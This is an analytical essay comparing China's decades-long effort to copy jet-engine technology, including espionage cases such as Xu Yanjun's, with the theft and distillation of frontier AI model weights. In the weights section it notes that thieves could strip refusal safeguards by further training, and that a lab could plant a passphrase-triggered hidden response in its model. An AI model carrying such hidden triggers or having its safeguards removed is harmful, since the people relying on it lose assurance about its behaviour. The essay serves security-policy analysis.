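Blade makers start with nickel and add about ten other elements. Aluminium forms tiny hard particles that strengthen the metal, and rhenium slows its gradual stretching under load. A thief can read this recipe in a specification, and a laboratory can work out most of it from a sample. But a few parts per million of sulphur can make the blade's coating flake off, so the factory must also learn to keep its metal extremely pure.

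Casting is harder. Metal normally solidifies as many small crystals, and a hot blade stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. A foundry avoids this by growing the whole blade as a single crystal. Workers put a ceramic core, shaped like the blade's internal air passages, inside a mould and pour molten alloy around it in a vacuum. They then lower the mould out of the furnace at a few millimetres a minute. The metal freezes from the bottom up, and a narrow spiral channel lets only one crystal grow into the blade. If the mould moves too fast or too slowly, unwanted crystals form. The right speed depends on the blade, the mould and the furnace.

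After dissolving the core, workers use lasers or electric sparks to drill rows of holes about half a millimetre wide. Air from the compressor flows out through these holes and covers the blade in a cooler layer. A hole 10 percent too narrow lets through about 19 percent less air, and by a common rule of thumb, a blade that runs 10 to 15 °C too hot loses half its life. The small mistakes that Mauro Gilli listed for Gady also included impurities in cast blades and variations in the width of cooling holes.

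The blade then gets a metal layer to resist corrosion and a thin ceramic layer to resist heat. The layers expand at different rates on every flight, so the ceramic soon comes off a badly prepared surface. Finally, inspectors X-ray the blade, measure its airflow and look for cracks. If one blade in 1,000 passes inspection with a dangerous hidden flaw, about 7 percent of engines with 70 such blades will contain at least one flawed blade.

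| Step | What a drawing or specification gives | What the factory learns by practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | The elements and their proportions | How to keep impurities out of every batch |
| Casting | The blade's shape and the crystal's direction | Furnace settings, and how to stop the core from shifting |
| Cooling holes | Their position, angle and width | How to drill thousands without cracking the metal |
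| Coating | Its materials and thickness | How to prepare the surface so that the coating stays on |
| Inspection | The permitted limits | Which flaws grow in use and which are harmless |

Every step also produces scrap. In a hypothetical factory where 90 percent of blades pass each of the five steps, 59 percent survive to the end, and workers must start about 119 blades to get a set of 70. If only 60 percent pass each step, they must start about 900. Engineers can therefore know every dimension of a blade and still be unable to build engines in quantity. Stolen process sheets would give them better starting settings, but those settings would be for a different factory's furnace.

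### What China bought

China legally obtained the AL-31, a Russian fighter engine, with the Su-27 fighters it bought in the early 1990s, and it later ordered more of the engines for its own aircraft. The designers of China's WS-10 engine also reportedly worked from the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine that China could buy openly and whose core came from an American bomber engine. Chinese engineers could therefore examine a Russian fighter engine and a Western engine core long before the known hacking began.

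Salyut, a Russian company that made AL-31 engines, reportedly refused to sell China the source code for the engine's control system, and China may have spent nearly twenty years writing its own.

### What China tried to steal

The largest known hacking campaign against engine makers targeted an airliner engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment (Superseding)* (2018) accuses the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service, of directing it from January 2010 to May 2015. A French and an American company were developing the engine together, while a Chinese state company worked on a comparable one. In January 2014 a Chinese employee of the French company infected a company laptop with a USB drive and texted his handler, "The horse was planted this morning." Prosecutors also allege that the hackers packed up confidential files at a parts maker in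 Arizona and stole data from another in Oregon.

The description fits the LEAP, which GE builds with the French company Safran. China's C919 airliner used a version of the LEAP when it began commercial flights in May 2023, eight years after the campaign ended. The hacking had not yet given China an engine that could replace the LEAP.

Xu Yanjun, an officer in the same Jiangsu branch, wanted the carbon-fibre composite fan that GE makes for the front of its large airliner engines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, no other company had managed to duplicate the fan module. In March 2017 a GE engineer received a LinkedIn invitation to lecture at a university in Nanjing. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024) recounts that he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer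 before the trip. He met Xu, who was using a false name, and received $3,500.

The FBI questioned the engineer that November, and he agreed to help. In January 2018 Xu asked for details of GE's design process and received a two-page document that GE and the FBI had chosen. He then arranged to meet the engineer in Belgium and asked him to bring his work computer. When police arrested Xu there in April, he had blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes.

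Xu may have obtained something before the FBI stepped in, since he told the engineer the earlier files contained "pretty good stuff". But the jury convicted him of trying to steal the fan technology, not of obtaining it. He received 20 years in prison and lost his appeal in July 2024. Four months later President Biden released him in a prisoner swap, according to Fox News.

The court had to put a price on the theft Xu had intended. GE estimated that developing one engine cost $107 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese rival would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year, or about $50 million. Xu's lawyers called any such loss speculative and argued for zero. None of these figures measures how much sooner China would have had the fan. The fan would have done little for a fighter, whose engines have much smaller fans.

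Yu Long's case is more relevant to fighters. He was a senior engineer at an American research centre from 2008 to 2014, where, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, his work included the F119 and F135, the engines of the F-22 and F-35. He planned to use his knowledge and materials at Chinese state universities. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents from United Technologies* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty that year to charges over stealing military program documents and taking them to China. South China Morning Post's *Chinese man charged with trying to take US military information to China* reported that customs officers had found equations and test results on titanium for military aircraft in his luggage. Titanium is useful in the cooler parts of an engine but cannot withstand the heat of the turbine.

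Others tried to get whole engines. OODA Loop's *China Accused of Trying To Acquire Fighter Engines, UAV* (2015) describes charges that Wenxia Man and Xinsheng Zhang tried to export F119, F135 and older F110 fighter engines to China. In a separate case, Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024) reports that a jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE engineer who had stolen trade secrets on turbines, of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

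| Case | Target | Civil or military | What the thieves got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu hackers | An airliner engine and its parts | Civil | Data from parts makers, according to prosecutors |
| Xu Yanjun | GE's composite fan | Civil | Perhaps some training files, then two pages from the FBI |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | GE turbine technology | Mainly civil | Trade secrets |
| Yu Long | Documents on military programs | Military | Documents that he took to China |
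| Man and Zhang | Complete fighter engines | Military | No engines |

No public case involves the theft of the full process for casting a fighter's turbine blades. The F-35 files the NSA listed as stolen included engine schematics, but schematics do not normally contain foundry settings. Court cases may understate how successful thieves have been, because the most successful ones are the least likely to appear in court.

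### The WS-10 and the WS-15

China began the WS-10 after abandoning an earlier engine, the WS-6. It wanted an engine comparable to the AL-31. The more powerful WS-15 followed a few years later.

| | WS-10 | WS-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Development began | 1986 | Early 1990s |
| Reported trouble | Too little thrust in 2004, too heavy in 2005, unreliable in 2010 | Failed trials in 2019 |
| First flights on a fighter | Between 2002 and 2004 | 2022 or 2023 |
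| First service use | About 2010, on the J-11B | Unconfirmed in December 2026 |
| Maximum thrust | 142–156 kilonewtons in the best versions | At least 160 in prototypes, with a goal of 178 |

In 2010 a WS-10 reportedly lasted only 30 hours, while an AL-31 ran for 400 before it needed an overhaul. The head of AVIC had admitted in 2009 that the engine's quality was unsatisfactory, and in 2011 AVIC began to tighten quality control throughout its factories. By then the engine was in production, and Chinese media counted 266 built from 2010 to 2012. In 2018 state media reported that better single-crystal blades had raised the engine's life from 800 hours to 1,500. These reports may define engine life differently, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

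China also began to trust the WS-10 in single-engine fighters. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in such an aircraft. At that rate, the chance of losing both engines in a twin-engine fighter would be one in a million, if the engines fail independently. The twin-engine J-11B had the WS-10 by about 2010, but the single-engine J-10C did not appear with it in Chinese media until March 2020.

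In March 2019, Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade, but that its most advanced engines "still explode in ground tests" and its engineers could not work out why. He probably meant the WS-15, one of which reportedly blew up in a ground test in 2015. J-20s with the WS-10C, an improved WS-10, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2021.

### Which J-20s have Chinese engines

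The WS-10C became the main engine of production J-20s, according to Newdick. In November 2026, People's Daily Online's *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か* described a full switch from imported engines to Chinese ones across the J-20 family. It is less clear whether China has replaced the Russian engines in every early J-20.

The WS-15 is not yet common and may not be in regular service. An executive of China's state engine company announced in March 2023 that production had begun, and a prototype of the upgraded J-20A reportedly flew with two WS-15s that year. But on 4 December 2026 Newdick identified the engines on two production J-20As at Zhuhai as WS-10-series, based on their nozzles. He suggests that the WS-15 may still need development or have faults, or that China may consider the latest WS-10s good enough. Slow WS-15 production could also be the reason, since building about 120 J-20s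 a year takes 240 engines, plus spares.

Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that Chinese fighter engines were unlikely to catch up soon. The WS-10C weakens that forecast but does not refute it. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who credits the J-20's domestic engines with letting it cruise at supersonic speed. Nobody outside China has confirmed this, and China designed the WS-15 for that purpose. The F-22 has had an engine capable of supersonic cruise since 2005.

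### Did tacit knowledge make theft useless?

The WS-10's early failures are strong evidence that tacit knowledge matters. China had owned Russian AL-31 engines for nearly twenty years when its own engine was reportedly lasting 30 hours. Its engineers could measure the Russian blades, analyse the alloy and count the cooling holes. They mainly lacked the ability to make such parts consistently, which stolen drawings would not have given them.

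However, some of the delay had other causes. The missing control software was codified knowledge, so stealing Salyut's source code might have saved Chinese programmers years of work. Such software has reached China illegally before. Pratt & Whitney Canada admitted export offences over its help with a Chinese attack helicopter, which included supplying engine-control software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Technologies Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges for Helping China Develop*. Poor quality control also held back the WS-10, and the chance to buy Russian engines made the problem less urgent.

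The years since 2010 look more like a long delay followed by success. China paid for furnaces, test stands and many failed parts, and its workers gained experience by building hundreds of engines. This is consistent with tacit knowledge being important, but it counts against the idea that a lack of it can hold back a rich and patient state indefinitely.

Theft contributed almost nothing if manufacturing skill was the only serious obstacle, but if China succeeded through money and repeated trials, stolen data could have made some of those trials unnecessary. A designer who sees how an American blade is cooled may drop two of the three layouts he had planned to test. Such hints also become more useful as the factories improve.

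The dates limit how much the known thefts could have sped up either engine. The WS-10 was already entering service when the Jiangsu hackers began, so these thefts did not bring the original version into service sooner. They might have brought the WS-10C forward by up to a year, though no public evidence shows that they did. The WS-15 had run successfully on a test stand in 2005, two years before the earliest reported F-35 intrusions, and it has no confirmed service date from which to estimate any time saved.

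### Buying a way round the bottleneck

China did not make its aircraft wait for its engines. It put them into service with Russian engines and changed to Chinese ones later.

| Aircraft | In service with Russian engines | Chinese engines appear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-10 fighter | About 2005 | 2020 | About 15 years |
| J-15 carrier fighter | About 2013 | 2022 | About 9 years |
| Y-20 transport | 2016 | About 2023 | About 7 years |
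| J-20 stealth fighter | 2017 | 2021 | About 4 years |

The gaps roughly show how much time the imports saved. They probably overstate it, because without Russian engines China would have put more effort into its own or accepted worse ones. Even so, the J-20's four-year gap is longer than the zero to three years that the F-35 files might have saved, so legal purchases from Russia probably did more than hacking to bring the J-20 into service early.

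Imported engines also made stolen airframe data more valuable. Without them, the J-20 would have had to wait until 2021 for a Chinese engine, so finishing the airframe sooner would not have helped.

China fielded the J-20 earlier by accepting a weaker aircraft. Gilli and Gilli argued in The Diplomat that the J-20's underpowered engines limited it in close combat. Buying engines also left China dependent on Russia, which reportedly refused to sell more AL-31s unless China also bought Su-35 fighters. That gave China another reason to put the WS-10C into the J-20 while the WS-15 was still failing its trials.

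## Stolen AI model weights: a product that runs without being rebuilt

Chinese engineers had Russian AL-31 fighter engines for nearly twenty years before they could build a reliable engine of their own. A stolen AI model is much easier to use, because the copy is the finished product and the thief can make more without a factory.

The models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mainly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together hold its abilities. During training, software shows the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell inference over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

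A rival may also want a lab's algorithmic secrets, which are its unpublished methods for training models, but a rival that steals them still has to train a model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in because anyone with an account can collect the outputs.

### What a thief gets

RAND (2024) made the first full case for guarding weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts on security and AI, and concentrated on weights because they combine the results of everything expensive in training, including computing power, data and methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to pay for all of that to reproduce such weights, but could run stolen ones with only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers of calculation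 fit together.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights from thieves, describes weights as a developer's investment in "compact, executable form". An earlier essay, *Lock Down the Labs* from Situational Awareness, calls a finished model "a large file on a computer" and says labs should guard their secrets like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. That comparison understates what weights give a thief, who could run the model without rebuilding it but would still have to build the bomber from its blueprints.

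The table compares the two kinds of theft at each of the seven steps from a stolen aircraft drawing to a squadron that can fly.

| Step | Stolen aircraft files | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and translating | Find the useful drawings among hundreds of thousands of files | Very little, if the thief also has the code that runs the model |
| Understanding | Work out why the designers made their choices | Not needed to run the model |
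| Design | Redraw parts for a different aircraft | None |
| Tooling | Build and adjust factory machines | Obtain AI chips and set up software for them |
| Production | Make every part of every aircraft | Copy the file |
| Testing | Break parts on the ground, then fly | Check that the model works as well as the original |
| Integration | Make engines, sensors and software work together | Connect the model to data, tools and staff |

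Someone who steals a model's weights can skip almost all of the design and production work, which took China's aircraft and engine makers decades to master. Tupolev's engineers had three flyable B-29s and still had to make every part of each Tu-4, but someone with one copy of a model can make a thousand more in an afternoon.

A thief can also remove restrictions that paying customers have to accept. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with building weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of these safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them by training the model further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of removing them from one advanced Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

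### How many chips a trillion parameters need

A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up about one terabyte if each weight takes one byte. RAND's researchers thought that files this large would be easier to monitor because moving them produces a lot of traffic. Transferring a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A thief who limited the transfer to 10 megabits per second to make it less conspicuous would need about nine days.

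To run the model, AI chips must hold the weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four of them can hold the file. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese chip, has 128 gigabytes, so the same file needs eight.

The chips also need memory for the text that the model is working on. Software divides this text into tokens, or pieces of words, and four tokens make about three English words. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), from the anonymous blog insufferable.dev, reports that the first model by the Chinese company DeepSeek needed 389 gigabytes for every million tokens, and that its later V3.2 needed 48.

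Someone who steals a model also takes on its running costs, which depend partly on how much memory it uses per token. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, of which about 1,300 remain once the weights are loaded. If the stolen model uses memory as V3.2 does, the server has room for 27 million tokens, enough for about 270 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. If it uses as much memory per token as DeepSeek's first model, the server has room for only 33 such tasks.

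The server's speed also limits how many agents it can run. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. If the server can write 5,000 tokens a second, a cautious figure for a model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token, it could run 100 agents at 50 tokens a second each. A hundred agents are enough to be useful to a hacking unit. Andrew Lohn (2026), an AI security researcher, told a US government commission that an AI company called XBow had found more software flaws than any human and topped a ranking of people and firms paid to find them.

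The table uses the same assumptions for larger groups.

| Users | Work | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking unit | 100 agents at once | 1 | 8 |
| Armed forces of two million | 20 answers of 1,000 tokens per person in an eight-hour day | about 280 | about 2,200 |
| 100,000 researchers | One agent each, working all day | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 100,000 researchers | Ten agents each, working all day | 10,000 | 80,000 |

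Real numbers would be higher, because the table counts only what agents write, and they read much more than that. A 2024 RAND estimate, which put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, gives a rough check on the third row. At half a cent, 100,000 agents would cost about $720,000 a day, or $180 million over 250 working days. The thief would avoid the cost of training but spend about as much running the model for a year as Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra.

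A government could find 8,000 chips in a country whose largest technology companies own many more. Finding 80,000 would be harder, since those companies need chips to train their own models and serve their customers. American export controls, which restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but they would do little to stop a small unit from using it. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it did (Hampton, 2025, *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*).

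Outsiders already run model files of this size. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses, from start-ups to the largest corporations, were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which they can download, adapt and build into products. These companies did not need to know how to train the models.

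### What the file leaves out

Open-weight developers want people to use their models, so they publish the architecture and usually the code along with the weights. A lab whose weights were stolen would not provide these to the thief.

RAND's researchers did not expect a thief who had the weights to be stopped by not having the model's architecture. The architecture contains much less information than the weights, and many engineers need to know it, so one of them could leak it from memory. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

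*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online discussion, considers an unreleased model about which nothing is public. The stolen file would list the tables of numbers that make up the model, with their sizes and probably with helpful names. It might not specify the activation function, a simple formula applied between layers, but a thief could try the usual ones and see which worked best. One contributor guessed that rebuilding everything else would take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The contributor also recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of work to run Gemma, a Google open-weight model, even though they had a paper and some faulty code.

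The upper end of that range depends on hackers being able to reach the weights but not the code. Several contributors noted that this is unlikely, because a computer that serves the model needs both. Labs also keep copies in many places. *CloakLM* describes companies running models on rented chips and in shared data centres, using the same weights for millions of requests.

Even a thief who has the code may not have the chips it was written for. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Huawei's, so engineers would have to rewrite the parts that do the heavy calculation and check that the answers had not got worse. Chinese labs already do this kind of work for their own models, so they have the skills to adapt a stolen one. A country with no AI industry would find it much harder.

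To work as an agent, a model also needs software that gives it tools, keeps track of long tasks and recovers from mistakes. Some of this software is free. The House Homeland Security Committee describes an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But a model probably works best with the agent software its own developer built, so a thief who didn't steal that software too would get less from the weights.

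A military would also want to check the model for hidden behaviour. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that a lab could train its model to give a secret response only after a certain passphrase, which would help the lab recognise a stolen copy. A cautious general might worry that a hidden phrase could trigger something worse, much as Beria worried that the Americans were feeding his spies false data. Staff would then have to connect the model to classified files and learn when to trust it.

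This suggests that a thief who also takes the code and already operates large models can run stolen weights more or less directly. A leading Chinese lab would probably need a few weeks to get a basic service working, or a few months if it had to use different chips. For comparison, Toropov's team needed about 15 months to get its copy of the Sidewinder missile into mass production.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

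The theft of a model speeds up a program only until the thief could have had an equally good one by other means:

acceleration = (date when the best alternative matches the stolen model) − (date when the stolen model is working)

The best alternative to stolen weights might be a model that the thief's own country builds, or one that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he found the date when a publicly available closed model had first scored as well on a common index.

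The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November 2026. The model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. A spy who copied Fable 5.1 on its release day and ran it at once would have been only about two months ahead of people who waited for the free download. In Raschka's other examples, the gap ranges from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

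By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64, because 29 days had passed and its score had not changed. Anthropic had by then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index against Kimi's 337. A stolen model falls behind in the same way, while the lab it came from keeps training better ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* makes a similar point about American companies that rely on downloaded Chinese models. Each company controls the version it has, but "AI capability is an upgrade cycle". A thief who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep stealing new models, much as China had to keep ordering engines from Russia.

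A thief also gains less than these figures imply from stealing a model that the public can use, because foreigners can already reach it through an account or a middleman. The theft would mainly add secrecy and control. For example, a military could put classified documents into its own copy without sending them to an American company that might cut off its access.

An unreleased model is worth more to a thief. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that theft of internal models is the real danger to American interests. One recent case allows an estimate of the lead a private model can hold. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. In September, an American developer reported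 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks at a comparable level. The House Homeland Security Committee put the gap at five months.

| Stolen model | Alternative that caught up | Lead for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, on its release day | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| The first closed model as good as Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
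| The first closed model as good as DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Mythos Preview, for hacking only | Zhipu's model | about 5 months |
| Hypothetical internal model, six months before release | A later open-weight model | about 8 to 12 months |

The last row adds six months to the two-to-six-month range that Raschka found for several flagship releases. Any time the thief spends getting the model to work reduces each figure by the same amount. If that took two months, a 64-day lead would be nearly gone.

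*AI Security Priorities* warns that thieves could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The lags of late 2026 are too short to support that figure for a public model, and they support it for an internal one only if the lab is much further ahead than assumed in the last row. But five months can be a long time in hacking. A state that had Mythos Preview in April could have looked for flaws in foreign networks before defenders outside the lab's chosen partners had a comparable tool. Lohn told the commission that the AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws. A thief who stole the backlog could exploit those flaws at once, even without the model.

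Today's short lags might also lengthen. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into what China develops with its own chips, people and data, and what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. They ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Their division also matters for theft, because if American labs kept their best models to themselves, Chinese companies would have nothing new to distil, their own models would probably improve more slowly, and a stolen internal model would stay ahead for longer.

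The online post *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argues that China will probably steal American models and algorithmic secrets if powerful AI arrives soon, because American security will be inadequate. It concludes that the quality of China's own models matters less than people think. This is reasonable if China has enough chips to use what it steals, but less convincing if the race depends on running hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

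### Learning to train the next model

Weights contain what a model has learned, but very little about how its developers trained it. Banerjee expects thieves to learn the architecture from the weights and "not much else", unless the lab had trained the model on internal documents, in which case thieves might get it to repeat some of them. A reader replied that today's models do not reveal their training methods, and doubted that prompting would work.

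A thief can still use stolen weights to train new models. The stolen model can generate explanations and worked examples for a new model to learn from, with no limit on the number of queries and no company watching for suspicious accounts. This process, called distillation, is more efficient with the weights because they give the thief the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, while ordinary customers see only the words it outputs. Distillation should help the thief's own models approach the stolen one, but going well beyond it takes better training methods.

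The stolen model could also do some of the research. Banerjee thinks a theft would be most valuable if the model were unreleased and greatly sped up AI research, and he gives the example of a model that makes it five times faster. A lab that used such a model for three months would do fifteen months' work, a gain of a year. But AI research needs ideas and also chips to run experiments. If experiments took up half the original schedule and could not go any faster, and the model made the rest five times faster, research overall would be only about 1.7 times faster. Three months would then produce five months' work, a gain of two months.

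Algorithmic secrets are more directly useful for training than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as techniques, methods and know-how that exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. This makes them harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

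Stolen training methods can save a lot of computing. According to RAND, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing as the leader for the same result. If it stole the leader's methods and could apply them all, it could train a model as though it had eight times as many chips.

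The thief would still have fewer chips than the owner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that clever methods help a poorer lab catch up only if they help it much more than a richer one, since a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold when both use the same method. A stolen method does help the thief more, but only once, because the owner already had the benefit. Suppose the leader has ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient, giving it a thirtyfold effective advantage. Stealing the methods cuts that to tenfold, and stealing knowledge alone cannot cut it further.

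The thief also has to learn to use the methods, as engineers do with blueprints. A note that a certain way of ordering the training data works better may omit when it fails, or which settings it needs on a larger model. Some of what AI researchers know is tacit, such as how to tell early that an expensive training run is going wrong. Lohn listed "tacit knowledge for training" among the things that China may want to steal. Chinese labs already train models close to the frontier, so they are well placed to use such material but may also discover many of the methods themselves.

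| | Stolen weights | Stolen algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do first | Run the model | Plan a better training run |
| What the thief still needs | Chips for inference, code | Chips for training, data, skilled researchers |
| Time before it is useful | Weeks to months | Months, or until the next large training run |
| How it ages | Newer models overtake it | Other labs rediscover or publish the methods |
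| Closest weapon theft | A finished imported engine | Process sheets for making one |

### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

No public evidence confirms that any state has stolen the weights of a leading lab's closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. American officials' accusations against Chinese AI companies in September 2026 were about distillation.

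RAND's researchers counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company gave researchers access to it, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. These cases show that weights can leak and that the owner cannot undo the leak, but neither is known to have been an operation by a foreign state.

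The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A lab whose file was copied would still have the original, so it might not notice the theft, and if it did, it might not tell the public. A military that ran the copy on its own computers would have no reason to advertise it. Motives have also changed. Lohn argued that until recently China had little reason to steal AI models, and that hacking ability and the decision to withhold Mythos had now given it one.

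### Distillation, the nearest case on record

Distillation is the closest thing to a theft of weights that outsiders can study. A company sends many questions to a rival's model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company still needs chips, engineers and a good model to start from, and it gets an imitation of some of the rival model's abilities rather than a complete copy. Distillation therefore resembles the theft of weapons data more than the theft of weights does.

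American officials and companies have complained about the practice for about two years. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek collecting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

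The strongest official claim came on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind networks of middlemen known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it led to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs.

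The public advisory's summary gives no figure in months for "significantly shorter". It also lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before any of those three. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which would fit the dates, but then the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek made the model that first alarmed Washington.

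Moonshot's case is more informative. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was available around 9 June 2026 and Americans were using K3 by early September, so Moonshot had less than three months to collect the data, train on it and release the model. The data can only have influenced the last stages of training, but those stages are where models learn much of what they need for programming and other long tasks.

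SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger action, compiles the companies' own figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms, including 28.8 million to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP stresses that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

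Forty-five million exchanges contain little text compared with a model's training data. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 180 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the ten terabytes that GPT-4 reportedly trained on. Good answers to hard questions are more useful for training than average web pages, so their effect could be much larger than their share of the text. Still, the companies had to get most of their training data elsewhere.

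SCSP's comparison of American and Chinese scores also suggests that distillation does not explain all of China's progress. On an Epoch AI index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. It later narrowed to 5, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. China therefore closed most of the gap before the largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances, and that scores alone cannot separate those advances from the effects of distillation.

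Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors, some of them legitimate, are at least as important. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, puts more blame on distillation but still called it only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, as quoted in Just Security. The House Homeland Security Committee went further and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

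China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the day after it came out. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The ministry also told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Later that month, China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). American officials had a domestic audience to consider as well. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both accused China and reassured voters when he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

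*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open-weight models. They do this with permission, but it suggests that Chinese labs have produced models worth borrowing, which they could not have done by copying alone.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months distillation saved, but a forecast from late November gives a rough upper limit. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka put it at about three months. If both figures are right and measure roughly the same thing, the three pressures would add at most about six months. The loss of distillation would account for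 only part of that, so the saving would be a matter of months, even for companies that the agencies accuse of making distillation the core of their work.
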